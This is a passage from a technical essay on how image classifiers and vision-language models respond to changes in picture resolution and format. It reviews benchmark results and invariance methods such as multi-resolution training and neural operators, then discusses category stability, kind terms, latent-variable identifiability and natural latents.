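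Larger networks generally handled shrunken pictures better, but versions that expect larger inputs did worse, probably because the software had to enlarge the pictures more. Pathak and colleagues also trained a small set of added parameters to make a shrunken picture produce nearly the same embedding as the original. For MetaCLIP-B/16, this raised the average score at 16 pixels from 23.4% to 30.2%, but lowered the score at full size from 69.4% to 67.9%. Some of the failure at 16 pixels therefore came from the network rather than the missing detail.

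### Questions at twelve sizes

Most recent studies of resolution test vision-language models on questions about pictures, so, like REST, they provide only indirect evidence about categories.

The largest of these tests is *Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues took questions from 13 existing collections and discarded those that GPT-4o and InternVL-2.5-72B could both answer without the picture. People then selected 1,200 of the rest, 200 for each of six abilities, such as recognising the overall scene, reading text and mathematics. Li and colleagues saved each picture at 12 sizes, with the longer side ranging from 112 to 1,344 pixels, and tested eight models from 2024 and 2025.

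They measured stability in three ways. The first is the rank correlation between image size and accuracy, which equals 1 if accuracy rises each time size increases. The second, the *absolute continuous error*, is the sum of the absolute changes in accuracy between neighbouring sizes, Σ|Aᵢ₊₁ − Aᵢ|, where Aᵢ is the accuracy at size i. The third, the *relative continuous error*, divides this sum by the average accuracy to make strong and weak models easier to compare.

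They also compared two ways of handling large pictures. *Native* models process a picture at its original size, so the number of tokens varies, while *tiled* models cut it into smaller pictures.

| Model | Method | Accuracy at 112 | Accuracy at 1,344 | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | native | 36.2% | 59.9% | 0.299 | 0.547 |
| Kimi-VL | native | 36.9% | 57.3% | 0.226 | 0.437 |
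| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | tiled | 36.3% | 58.5% | 0.222 | 0.428 |
| InternVL-2.5 | tiled | 40.3% | 55.6% | 0.170 | 0.323 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | tiled | 42.0% | 53.8% | 0.159 | 0.306 |

Li and colleagues conclude that native models reach higher accuracy and tiled models are more robust. The evidence for this is weak, because Kimi-VL and MiniCPM-o 2.6 use different methods but score almost the same, and the models also differ in their training data.

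The continuous errors also count steady improvement as instability. MiniCPM-o 2.6 never became less accurate as resolution increased, so its entire error of 0.222 comes from improvement. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose by 0.237 overall, so only 0.062 of its error comes from drops and recoveries. With 1,200 questions, some of the small drops could be due to chance.

The effect of image size depended strongly on the task. In Li and colleagues' linear fits, going from 112 to 1,344 pixels raises accuracy by about 2 points for recognising the overall scene and about 46 points for reading text. When *VisualOverload* (2025) shrank very large, crowded pictures, InternVL3 models could still recognise most scenes but lost much of their ability to read text.

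Accuracy may also drop fairly sharply below a threshold resolution. In *VisualDeltas* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy stayed between 66.6% and 68.0% as the resolution fell to 40% of the original, then dropped to 56.5% at 20% and 33.4% at 10%.

To separate the effect of detail from that of token count, Li and colleagues added blank borders to small pictures, which gave Qwen2.5-VL more tokens but no new information. Accuracy on 448-pixel pictures rose from 53.2% to 55.3% when the border brought them to 896 pixels, but fell to 52.5% at 1,344 pixels. These changes are small and irregular, so it is hard to tell a real effect from noise.

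*Super-resolution* software, which enlarges a picture and fills in plausible detail learned from other pictures, had a clearer effect. Using it to enlarge pictures from 224 to 448 pixels raised accuracy from 44.5% to 47.3%, about a third of the way to the 53.2% for real 448-pixel pictures. But in Pathak and colleagues' test, every super-resolution program they compared made recognition worse. At 32 pixels, accuracy fell from 51.2% to 48.0% with the best program and to 26.9% with the worst. Their pictures were much smaller, so the software had to invent more of the detail. It could also add a face to a blurred upright shape and make a mannequin look like a man.

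Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of Qwen2.5-VL on spatial reasoning questions using images of many sizes. Its average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.8%, and its relative error fell from 0.461 to 0.433. But its absolute error barely changed, from 0.224 to 0.220. Relative error is absolute error divided by accuracy, so most of the apparent gain in stability comes from the higher accuracy.

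### Enlarged pictures and blank borders

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested four families of vision-language models on 49 kinds of image distortion. Resampling and bending the image caused the largest drops in accuracy, up to 34 points. How bad an image looked was a poor guide to how much accuracy fell.

In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) tried to find out which part of the processing fails. They tested ten models on 1,000 questions. They enlarged pictures by factors of 1.5 to 6, which spreads the same content over more pixels and usually more tokens. Separately, they placed the original picture on a larger white canvas, which leaves its pixels unchanged but can change the number of tokens, the tiling and where the patch boundaries fall.

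A model that copes well with one change of image size may cope badly with another. One measure takes the questions a model answers correctly at the original size and averages the share it still answers correctly across the altered versions. Pixtral-12B scored 0.890 when pictures were enlarged but only 0.521 when the canvas grew in one direction. Qwen3-VL-8B did better with the larger canvas (0.842) than with enlarged pictures (0.683).

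A long, narrow canvas generally did more harm than one that grew in both directions, even though it produced fewer tokens. Pixtral-12B scored 0.707 on the canvas that grew in both directions. Schild and de Melo attribute the difference to the way models encode positions, which may work poorly for shapes that were rare in training. If blank tokens alone caused the harm, the larger canvas should have been worse. When they replaced the irrelevant parts of other pictures with white, every model's answers improved, so white areas are not harmful in themselves.

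Their second measure is the share of originally wrong answers that become right after a change. It mostly ranged from 0.29 to 0.49, which they take as evidence that many errors come from the processing and not from an inability to answer. But guessing could produce similar figures. On a yes-or-no question, any change to a wrong answer makes it right, and on a question with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. The figures would be more convincing if they were compared with results from repeating the questions with unchanged pictures.

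Newer models are still sensitive to image size. *ResVision* describes a program that estimates how much fine detail a picture contains and resizes it accordingly before the model receives it. This raised Kimi-K3's average score across 29 tests from 75.66% to 77.30%, and Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next's from 71.96% to 74.72%. The developers measured these gains themselves, but the results show how much a model's score can change when the same scene is presented at a different size.

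### A difference of one pixel

Lin and colleagues isolated the effect of tiling more carefully. They call the tiling and token grid that a model uses for a picture its *visual configuration*. For each question, they made two pairs of pictures. The two pictures in each pair differed by only one pixel in height or width, and this difference changed the configuration in only one of the pairs. They then counted how often a model answered correctly for one picture of a pair and wrongly for the other.

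Such flips were on average 5.59 percentage points more common when the configuration changed. The study covers seven models and four collections of questions about photographs, text, documents and charts. The difference was positive in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and collection, and in 19 of them the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Some samples were small, with as few as 22 questions for the two InternVL models. The models always chose their most likely next word, so randomness in the answers can't explain the flips.

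Crossing a boundary changes both the pixels and the configuration. To separate the two effects, Lin and colleagues processed each picture under both configurations. Changing only the configuration caused 3.56 to 7.93 points more flips, depending on the model family, than changing the picture by one pixel and keeping the configuration. This is strong evidence that the processing causes much of the instability, because the model received the same picture both times.

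Using one configuration for both pictures reduced the disagreement in all four families tested, but it did not always make the answers more accurate. The configuration with more tokens or tiles raised MiniCPM-V-4.5's accuracy by 3.03 points but used 37.6% more tokens. Neither configuration improved Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy.

Lin and colleagues next collected 300 wrong answers that became right when they changed only the configuration. Keeping the tokens that had led to the wrong answer, they asked the model to read out the relevant part of the picture, with a hint about the field or its location where necessary. The model read it completely in 178 cases, or 59.3%. In these cases, the information had reached the language model, but the model did not use it to answer the original question. In the other 122 cases, the encoder may have lost the information, or the hints may not have been good enough.

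An experiment on LLaVA-NeXT supports the same explanation. Lin and colleagues blocked the language model's access to the tokens for the relevant part of the picture, and subtracted the effect of blocking an equal number of other tokens. The answer changed in 82.1% of cases under the configuration that had given the right answer, but in only 38.5% under the other. When they instructed the model to read that part, blocking it had about the same effect under both configurations. Changing the configuration therefore seems to have weakened the link between the question and the relevant part of the picture.

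With enough help, the models answered 173 of the 178 readable cases correctly (97.2%). This is a generous upper limit, because it counts a case as solved if any of several kinds of help worked, and some of it relied on human annotations or the correct field values. Asking the models to check their answers fixed only 33 cases.

*ResVision* found a similar gap in counting. It tested Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next on rows of 6 to 20 objects drawn across a strip ten tokens wide, and trained a linear classifier to predict the number of objects from the model's image tokens. The classifier was right on every test strip. The model itself counted at least 93.3% of the strips correctly when there were fewer than ten objects, 26.7% when there were ten, and none when there were more. The classifier had an easier task, since it only had to choose among seven possible numbers and may have relied on the total area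 the objects covered. But the tokens still differed with the number of objects, so the model's wrong counts don't show that the encoder had lost this information.

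## Building systems that ignore resolution and format

Engineers can try to prevent these failures by building a system whose answer stays the same at every size and in every format. A function f is *invariant* under a change T if f(T(x)) = f(x) for every input x. It is *equivariant* if f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)), where T′ is the matching change to the output. Suppose T shifts a photograph of a man ten pixels to the left. A classifier should be invariant, because the photograph still shows a man. A program that outlines the man should be equivariant, because the outline should also move ten pixels to the left.

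Changing a picture's resolution changes its input space, so the system needs a function fₙ for each picture width n. If T enlarges a picture x from 32 to 224 pixels wide, invariance means that f₂₂₄(T(x)) = f₃₂(x).

### Converting every input to one standard form

If a conversion s gives the same result for every version of a picture, so that s(T(x)) = s(x), then f(s(x)) is invariant for any classifier f, with no further training. Decoding PNG and TIFF files into the same grid of pixels works this way. For changes of size, *Resolution-Invariant Image Classification based on Fourier Neural Operators* (Kabri, Roith and colleagues, 2023) mentions resizing every input to the training resolution. This takes little computation, but the result is only roughly invariant, because shrinking a picture and enlarging it again leaves it blurrier than the original.

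A standard form can also create instability. Suppose some files hold photographs and others hold negatives, with no record of which is which. Software could reverse every picture whose average pixel value is above 127.5. A photograph and its negative would then produce the same standard picture, because their averages add up to 255. But slightly more sunlight could raise a photograph's average from 127.4 to 127.6, and the software would then give the classifier the negative instead of the photograph.

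The resizing program in *ResVision* uses a more elaborate standard form. It estimates the frequency f of the picture's fine detail, in cycles of light and dark per pixel. If each image token is p pixels wide, scaling the picture by a factor s leaves pf/s cycles per token. To reach a target of τ cycles per token, the program sets s = pf/τ, while keeping the number of tokens within fixed limits. With p = 32, f = 0.05 and τ = 0.8, it doubles the picture's width and height, which quadruples the number of tokens.

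Enlarging a picture to twice its width halves f and therefore s, so the original and the enlarged copy should reach the model at about the same size. The match is approximate because the program measures detail in tiles of a fixed number of pixels. A shrunken picture that has lost detail may reach the model at a different size.

The main experiments measured accuracy, not whether a model gives the same answer for two versions of a picture. Choosing a size for each picture gave higher accuracy than giving every picture the same number of tokens. On a set of five tests, Kimi-K3 scored 78.7% with about 2,048 tokens per picture, 73.6% with 5,120, and 82.0% when the adaptive program chose the size.

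The full system also lets the model ask for enlarged crops and sends the whole picture again with each one. In a test on 50 pictures, Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next matched an enlarged detail to its place in the scene 72% of the time when it received both the crop and the whole picture, and 40% to 58% of the time when it received the crop alone. Across four models and 29 tests, average accuracy was 72.05% without any of these changes, 73.99% with resizing alone and 75.93% with the full system, which took 1.07 to 1.36 times as long to answer.

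### Training on several sizes at once

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition*, trained one network on ImageNet photographs at five sizes and penalized it for giving different answers at different sizes. They took one random crop from each photograph and resized it to widths from 96 to 224 pixels. The network used the same filters at every size but separate normalization parameters for each, because its features have different statistics at different sizes.

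The penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, Σ p(c) ln(p(c)/q(c)), where p(c) and q(c) are the probabilities that the network gives category c at the larger and smaller sizes. With only two categories, if the network gives "man" a probability of 0.9 at the larger size and 0.6 at the smaller one, the penalty is 0.23. It is zero if the probabilities match. A network that called every picture "man" would also have a penalty of zero, so training still needs the usual reward for correct labels.

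Training pushes the output at each size toward a weighted combination of all five outputs, and also pushes the outputs at smaller sizes toward those at larger ones. The table shows the percentage of photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly.

| Width in pixels | Trained at 224 only | A separate network for each size | One network, no penalty | One network with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
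| 224 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 78.9 | 79.3 |
| 192 | 75.5 | 76.4 | 78.1 | 78.8 |
| 160 | 72.4 | 75.3 | 76.9 | 77.9 |
| 128 | 66.8 | 73.5 | 74.9 | 76.3 |
| 96 | 54.9 | 70.7 | 70.2 | 72.7 |

At 96 pixels, joint training without the penalty did slightly worse than a network trained only at that size. Adding the penalty raised accuracy by 2.5 points.

A network can be more accurate at every size and still classify the same photograph differently at different sizes. The smaller ResNet-18 classified 12.2% of the photographs correctly at 224 pixels but wrongly at 96. Since its accuracy was 73.1% at 224 pixels and 64.1% at 96, it must have classified another 3.2% correctly only at 96. So it was right at exactly one of the two sizes for 15.4% of the photographs, compared with 18.0% for separate networks and 18.9% for joint training without the penalty. Lost detail must explain some of the remaining disagreement,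 but it can't explain the 3.2% that were right only at the smaller size. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model on many sizes, its accuracy likewise improved more than its stability.

Processing each photograph at all five sizes takes about 2.8 times as much computation as processing it at only the largest. This is no more than training five separate networks would take, and the single network has 24.6 million parameters, compared with 121.9 million for five. For a size between two of the trained ones, Wang and colleagues interpolate the rescaling numbers, and they report that accuracy stays high.

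### Building a symmetry into the network

Engineers can design a network to be invariant to shifts in position before any training. A convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere, so it is equivariant under shifts, meaning that shifting the image shifts the layer's output by a corresponding amount, apart from effects at the edges. Averaging that output over all positions gives a score that doesn't depend on where an object appears in the image. In practice, moving the filter several pixels at a time weakens this invariance.

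For other changes, one can average a classifier's scores over all versions of the picture. If R turns a picture by 90 degrees, the new score is

F(x) = ¼ [f(x) + f(Rx) + f(R²x) + f(R³x)].

Rotating the picture by a quarter turn only reorders the four terms, so F is exactly invariant under quarter turns, but it takes four times as much computation. The same method works for any finite set of changes in which every change can be undone and any two combine into a change that is also in the set.

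Averaging a classifier's outputs across formats can remove more than the engineer intended. For the simple classifier with one weight per pixel, the totals for a picture and its negative always add up to 255S, where S is the sum of the weights. Their average is therefore 255S/2 for every picture, so the averaged classifier is invariant but can't distinguish men from mannequins or noise. A network with several layers could avoid this by using edges, which stay in the same place in a negative.

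### Transformers that accept any size

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and adds to each a *position embedding*, a list of numbers that encodes where the patch was. With patches 16 pixels wide, a square picture 224 pixels wide gives a grid of 14 by 14 patches. At 448 pixels the grid is 28 by 28, and a network trained on the smaller grid has no position embeddings for most of the patches in the larger one.

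*VariViT* (2026) describes FlexiViT as resizing the grid of position embeddings by interpolation and adapting to different patch sizes. If the patch width doubles along with the picture width, for example, the number of patches stays at 196. NaViT keeps each picture's original size and proportions and packs patches from several pictures into one sequence. This preserves detail, but standard attention compares every patch with every other, so going from 196 patches to 784 multiplies the comparisons by 16.

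Later designs mostly try to reduce these drawbacks. *VariViT* keeps the patch size fixed and selects position embeddings instead of interpolating them, because interpolation takes a lot of computation for three-dimensional images and may lose information. *FAVE* (2026) processes only selected regions of an image, each with a patch grid that fits the region's original size and shape.

None of these designs forces the network to give the same answer for an image at two sizes, though the word "invariant" can obscure this. Kashefi and Mukerji (2024), in *A novel Fourier neural operator framework for classification of multi-sized images*, call their type of network invariant to image size because it accepts images of any size without modification. That is a much weaker property than f(T(x)) = f(x).

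### Pictures as samples of a continuous function

*Discretisation invariance* is a requirement on the output as well. The definition treats a digital picture as samples of a continuous function u, which gives the brightness at every point of the scene's image. If uₙ holds the values of u on a grid n points wide, the network's output fₙ(uₙ) must approach a fixed limit f(u) as n grows. *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?* (Subedi and Tewari, 2026) restates the formal definition, which also requires the largest error over any compact set of functions to shrink to zero.

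For example, suppose the brightness of a strip at position x is x², where x runs from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right edge. A camera samples the brightness at n evenly spaced points, starting from the left edge.

| Number of points | Sum of the values | Average of the values |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.219 |
| 32 | 10.2 | 0.318 |
| 224 | 74.2 | 0.331 |

The sum grows without limit, while the average approaches 1/3, the true average brightness. A network that uses averages can therefore be discretisation invariant, with scores that converge as the number of points grows, and still give the same strip different labels at two particular sizes. If it calls a strip "light" when the average exceeds 0.32, it will label this one "dark" at 32 points and "light" at 224.

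Ordinary convolutional networks are sensitive to resolution because each filter covers a smaller region of the image as the resolution increases (Auras, Burger and colleagues, *A neural operator view on U-Nets for inverse imaging problems*, 2026).

*Neural operators* are networks designed to be discretisation invariant. The best-known type, the Fourier neural operator, describes a picture as a sum of waves. Each layer calculates the strength of each wave, multiplies the strengths of the waves with the fewest cycles by learned numbers, discards the other waves and converts the result back into a picture. The layer usually also combines this result with a simpler calculation at each point. A wave with five cycles across the picture has five cycles at every resolution, so the layer can use the same learned numbers when the resolution changes.

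If a picture contains only waves that both grids can represent, the calculated strengths are exactly equal on both. Real photographs also contain finer patterns, which cause aliasing on a coarse grid. A network's non-linear steps create new fast waves too. For example, squaring a wave with 5 cycles produces one with 10, which looks like 6 cycles on a grid 16 points wide. Auras and colleagues mention a stricter family of networks designed to prevent aliasing. One of them, the convolutional neural operator, works at a single input resolution and resizes everything else to it, so it still relies on a standard form.

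Kabri and colleagues prove that, at any one picture size, a convolutional layer can be converted into a Fourier layer that gives identical outputs, and vice versa. The two layers differ only at other sizes, so pictures of one size cannot show which layer extends the category correctly to other sizes, just as emeralds examined before 2030 cannot show whether emeralds are "green" or "grue". The conversion can also add many weights. A 3 by 3 filter has nine, but its exact Fourier version for a 32 by 32 picture can need about a thousand, because the waves extend across the whole picture and the filter covers only a small part of it.

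### Tests on grids absent from training

Textbook accounts often present good performance on finer grids as a consequence of discretisation invariance. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) gives the example of a fluid flow model that trains on 64 by 64 grids and then predicts on 256 by 256 grids. *Emulating spatially extended systems using Fourier Neural Operator* (2026) calls this ability the "immediate consequence" of discretisation invariance.

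Subedi and Tewari show that discretisation invariance does not guarantee accurate predictions on a finer grid. Discretisation invariance concerns the input grid, but predicting on a finer grid requires output values at points that had none in training. They construct a set of simple linear problems in which one example is enough to learn the output perfectly on the training grid. They prove that on a grid m times as fine, the average squared error can remain at least (a²/4)(1 − 1/m) however many examples the learner gets, where every input value has size between a and 1. For a = 1 and m = 4, this lower bound is 3/16. The learner fails because the problems agree at every training point but can differ arbitrarily between those points.

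The theorem no longer applies if the outputs are smooth enough. Subedi and Tewari prove that the error on the finer grid is bounded if values at nearby points a distance d apart differ by at most c·d^α, for fixed numbers c and α. Many physical quantities, such as temperature, meet this condition. A map that labels each point of a photograph "man" or "not man" doesn't, because the label changes abruptly at the man's outline. If the outline is simple, though, this would cause problems only near it.

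A classifier that returns one label for a whole picture has no output grid, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. But it has a similar gap on the input side, because it can't learn how to use finer detail from coarse training pictures.

Experiments on physical problems confirm that accuracy often falls on new grids. In *Imposing Boundary Conditions on Neural Operators via Learned Function Extensions* (2026), a neural operator was trained with boundary conditions given at 669 points. Its error was 0.68% at that resolution, 3.15% with 1,004 points and 8.37% with 286. Another setup trained at the same resolution had errors of 1.44% and 3.11% on the two new grids, so the design makes a large difference. *DyMixOp* (2025) reports that a Fourier neural operator's error stayed high on finer grids for one equation and grew for another.

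Researchers have proposed several repairs, including shift-equivariant networks. According to Subedi and Tewari, Sakarvadia and colleagues tested these repairs in 2025, found that none was reliable across resolutions, and recommended training at several resolutions instead. That can work, but the network has then already seen the new resolution during training.

Ordinary networks may also be less sensitive to resolution than the theory suggests. Auras and colleagues trained neural operators and a standard convolutional network, the U-Net, to repair simulated X-ray scans with missing angles, at 64, 128 and 256 pixels. The U-Net handled changes of resolution better than they had expected. The scans showed only random ellipses, and the task was to restore a picture, so the result may not carry over to recognising men in photographs.

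### A fixed number of tokens at every resolution

In *ReDT*, Arab, Wu and Bai (2026) apply the same idea to networks that reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from several photographs. They shrank photographs to a low resolution and enlarged them again without adding detail. Two existing networks still produced worse reconstructions as the image size increased, much as they did with real high-resolution photographs.

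ReDT combines the tokens of each photograph into a fixed number of summary tokens, 512 in the image encoder and 64 in the later part that compares photographs. Each summary is an average of the original tokens, weighted by learned numbers and by the area each token covers. For example, two patches of equal area with the values 10 and 20 have an average of 15. If a finer grid splits the second patch into four, a plain average of the five values gives 18, but an area-weighted average still gives 15.

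Arab and colleagues measured the distance between the points ReDT reconstructed and the true ones. This error was 0.1137 with photographs of about 1,280 by 720 pixels, 0.1140 at 1,920 by 1,080 and 0.1249 at 2,560 by 1,440. ReDT is fairly stable, but its error is 10% higher at the largest size than at the smallest. Without the summary tokens, the error rose by 21% between the first two sizes, and the computer ran out of memory at the third.

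The training data mixed standard and high-definition photographs, so these results don't show that ReDT can handle resolutions far from those it trained on. But the rival networks received the same training, so the mixture alone doesn't explain ReDT's advantage. The number of summary tokens also has to be chosen carefully, since halving the encoder's tokens from 512 to 256 more than tripled the error.

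Arab and colleagues use "discretisation invariant" to mean convergence, and they state that outputs at two finite resolutions need not be equal. Their argument covers the main part of the network but not the last stages, which produce the reconstruction. ReDT is a promising way to process pictures of different sizes, but it does no classification, so it provides no direct evidence about categories.

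### Losing a useful difference

A system built to ignore a difference between inputs can't use that difference to tell categories apart. A classifier that gives the same answer after every rotation must give the same answer for 6 and 9, because turning one by 180 degrees produces the other. More training cannot help, because the design forces both digits to get the same label.

Size is a similar case. A man 1.8 metres tall, photographed from 5 metres away, fills as much of the picture as an 18-centimetre figurine photographed from 50 centimetres. Turnbull and Čevora (2023) point out in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task* that photographers often centre and frame an object so that its real size is lost. A depth sensor could restore this information, but a network built to ignore absolute size would discard it again. Surrounding objects, such as a teacup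 beside the figure, can also reveal its size, provided the software doesn't crop them out.

Engineers can reduce the damage by keeping intermediate steps equivariant, so that size and direction remain available until the last step, or by limiting the invariance to small changes. Invariance to small changes can only be approximate, because some small change has to alter the label. If no turn of one degree did, then 180 such turns in a row would not either, and a 6 would get the same label as a 9.

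### Why some small change must alter the label

The same problem arises for any classifier that uses more than one label if its input space is *connected*, meaning that it doesn't fall into separate pieces. A classifier is stable at a picture if all sufficiently similar pictures get the same label. If pixel values can be any numbers between 0 and 255, no classifier that labels some pictures "man" and others "not a man" can be stable at every picture.

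To prove this, we start with a picture a labelled "man" and a picture b labelled "not man". Blending them equally gives the picture halfway between. Whatever its label, one half of the line from a to b still has different labels at its ends. We halve that part in the same way and repeat, always keeping a half whose ends have different labels. These parts shrink towards a single picture. There are pictures with each label arbitrarily close to it, so the classifier is not stable there.

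Turnbull and Čevora give a more general version. If a classifier were stable everywhere, the pictures it labels "man" and those it labels "not man" would form two open sets that don't overlap and together fill the input space, which is impossible in a connected space. The proof shows only that for some pictures, an arbitrarily small change can alter the label, and most small changes may not. Their conclusion that these pictures change label under "any" perturbation is therefore too strong.

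Digital pictures store whole numbers, so their input space isn't connected in this sense, but a similar argument applies. One can turn any 1,024-pixel grey picture into any other by changing one pixel by one shade at a time, in at most 1,024 × 255 = 261,120 steps. If the first picture is labelled "man" and the last is not, at least one of these steps changes the label.

This matters less if the pictures near the boundary never occur. A street camera would not photograph a blend of a man and a lamp post, so a classifier could still be stable on every real picture of either. But some categories do blend into each other in real pictures. If someone photographs a boy every day until he is thirty, a classifier that calls the first picture "not man" and the last one "man" must change its answer between two consecutive days. It could output a probability that rises gradually, but anyone who needs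 a yes or no must still pick a threshold.

Turnbull and Čevora recommend higher resolution as a partial remedy because they calculate that the unstable regions' share of the input space shrinks as resolution increases. Their calculation treats all possible pictures as equally likely, and nearly all of those are noise, so the result is weak evidence about photographs.

### Choosing the changes in advance

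All of these methods require someone to specify which changes to ignore, as does Halpern and Koller's limited invariance for probabilities. Converting inputs to a standard form requires a conversion for every format. Penalising disagreement requires several versions of each training picture, and averaging over versions requires a list of them. Discretisation invariance covers finer samples of the same quantity, so it helps with a sharper camera of the same kind but not with a radar.

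If engineers know before training that a car will have a radar, they can treat each photograph and its matching radar record as two versions of one scene and penalise the network when its outputs for the two disagree. But a network trained only on photographs has no rule for interpreting records from a radar added later, even if it can handle many sizes and formats.

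## Defining a category by its hidden cause

A photograph of a man and a radar record of him may have no numbers in common, but the same man produced both. One could therefore define "man" by what produces the data instead of by a region of the input space. The definition would then stay the same when the sensor changes, though a learner would still have to work out how to recognise men in the new data. Such a learner would treat "a man is present" as a latent variable and infer its value from whatever data it received. However, several sets of latent variables may fit the data equally well.

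### Kind terms

The philosophical version of this idea comes from Saul Kripke's lectures *Naming and Necessity* (1970) and Hilary Putnam's essay *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). On an older view, "gold" applies to whatever fits a description such as "heavy yellow metal". Kripke and Putnam argued that the word applies to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples people call gold, even if nobody knows what that nature is. It turned out to be having atoms with 79 protons, so the word never applied to iron pyrite, even though pyrite can look like gold.

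Putnam imagined a planet whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. In 1750 nobody could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam held that "water", as people on Earth used it, already excluded the other liquid, so chemists later discovered what the word had applied to all along.

The labelled photographs serve as the classifier's samples. "Man" applies to anything of the same kind as the figures photographed. A mannequin is not of that kind, even if its small grey picture matches a man's exactly. Pictures from the sharper camera show that some of the system's old answers were wrong. This account applies the world test of sameness and gives a reason to prefer it.

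One objection is that every sample belongs to many kinds. Each man in the photographs is also a human being, a mammal and a physical object, so "the same kind as these" is ambiguous. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*. Pictures labelled "not man" rule out only the alternatives they show. If none of them shows a boy, the category could still include boys.

Another objection is that the boundary of "man", unlike that of "gold", is partly conventional. When Japan lowered its age of adulthood from 20 to 18 in April 2022, males of 18 and 19 legally became men with no change in their bodies or their photographs. People also disagree about how far "man" is a biological term and how far a social one. Being human may work like "gold", but people decide other parts of what "man" means. A latent variable such as age can carry over from one sensor to another, but people have to set the cut-off.

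### Two sets of causes for the same pictures

Suppose a program explains pictures with two latent variables, the height of the figure, h, and the brightness of the light, b. Each has a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, and the two are independent. The probability density of a pair is then

(1/2π) e^(−(h² + b²)/2).

The joint density of h and b depends only on the distance of the point (h, b) from the origin, so rotating the axes doesn't change it. For example, u = (h + b)/√2 and v = (h − b)/√2 are also independent and normal. Because h = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2, any formula that produces pictures from h and b can be rewritten in terms of u and v. The two models give every picture the same probability, so no number of pictures can distinguish them.

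The models lead to different categories, though. With h, an obvious category is "tall figure", or h > 0. With u, it is u > 0, which includes short figures in bright light. The boundaries of these categories cross at 45 degrees, so pictures in two wedges belong to one category but not the other. Together, the wedges cover 90 of the 360 degrees, or a quarter of all pictures.

The ambiguity partly disappears when the latent variables are not normal. If h and b are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, u reaches its maximum only when both equal 1, and v must then be 0, so u and v are no longer independent. *Independent component analysis* uses this effect to find independent sources behind mixed measurements. In 1994 Pierre Comon proved that if the measurements are weighted sums of the sources and at most one source is normal, the method can recover the sources except for their order, sign and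 scale.

A photograph is a nonlinear mixture of its causes rather than a weighted sum, because a man who steps in front of a wall hides it instead of adding to it. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that independence is not enough to identify the sources of such mixtures. For example, we can turn any two measurements of a picture, such as its average brightness and the width of its darkest patch, into an independent pair by keeping the brightness and replacing the width with its percentile among pictures of the same brightness. The percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every brightness, so it is independent of brightness. Brightness and the percentile together determine both original measurements, so they could be mistaken for the picture's independent causes. Keeping the width and replacing the brightness would give a different pair that meets the same conditions.

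Francesco Locatello, Stefan Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved a similar result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A *disentangled* representation has a separate variable for each independent aspect of the scene. For any set of independent latent variables, there are infinitely many other sets that fit the data equally well, in which every new variable depends on every old one. The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. The random starting point and the training settings often mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

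These theorems still allow a network to find the right variables, since its design may favour sensible ones. But that preference doesn't come from the data, and neither does the preference for one rule over another that fits the same examples.

### What makes the answer unique

Recording where each picture was taken can rule out the false causes. In a schoolyard, where boys and teachers mix, suppose h has variance 4 and b has variance 1. On a street at changing times of day, h has variance 1 and b has variance 4. In the schoolyard alone, halving h and then rotating the axes gives two variables, (h/2 + b)/√2 and (h/2 − b)/√2, that are also independent. On the street their covariance is (1/4 − 4)/2 = −1.875, so a model that must use the same independent variables in both places cannot use them.

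Ilyes Khemakhem, Diederik Kingma and colleagues (2020) extended this idea to nonlinear mixtures in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. The extra record can be a place, a time or a class label, as long as the distributions of the latent variables change enough with it.

Paired pictures can also help. If two photographs show the same man in different light, h stays the same and only b changes, but u and v both change. A learning algorithm that assumes some of the causes stayed constant can therefore reject u and v. Locatello, Ben Poole and colleagues (2020) showed that such pairs can be enough even when nobody records which causes changed.

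Another option is to intervene. If someone switches off a lamp, the change in the picture shows what b does. Kartik Ahuja, Divyat Mahajan and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain conditions, data from interventions that set a latent variable to a fixed value are enough to identify that variable up to shift and scale.

Each of these remedies needs somebody who knows where the pictures came from, which ones belong together or what was changed.

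### What every adequate model must contain

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from the same indeterminacy, which they associate with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Two models can make identical predictions and have completely different internal variables. Wentworth and Lorell look for latent variables that anyone else's model must also determine, whatever its other variables are, rather than for the one true set.

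They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to the same observations. The observations come in at least two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as two frames of a video. Their result uses two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once the latent variable is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the variable explains everything that connects them.
- **Redundancy:** each part alone is enough to determine the latent variable.

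A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives almost the same temperature, and the detailed motions in two distant chunks are nearly independent once the temperature is known.

Their central theorem is that every mediator determines every redundant variable. If Alice's variable meets the redundancy condition and Bob's meets the mediation condition, then Bob's variable determines Alice's. Intuitively, all information shared by X₁ and X₂ must pass through Bob's variable, and Alice's variable is part of that shared information.

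### A man in two video frames

Let M be a fair bit, 1 if a man is present and 0 if not. Each frame determines M exactly. Everything else in the frames, such as the grain of the picture, is independent, so the frames are independent given M. These two properties make M a natural latent.

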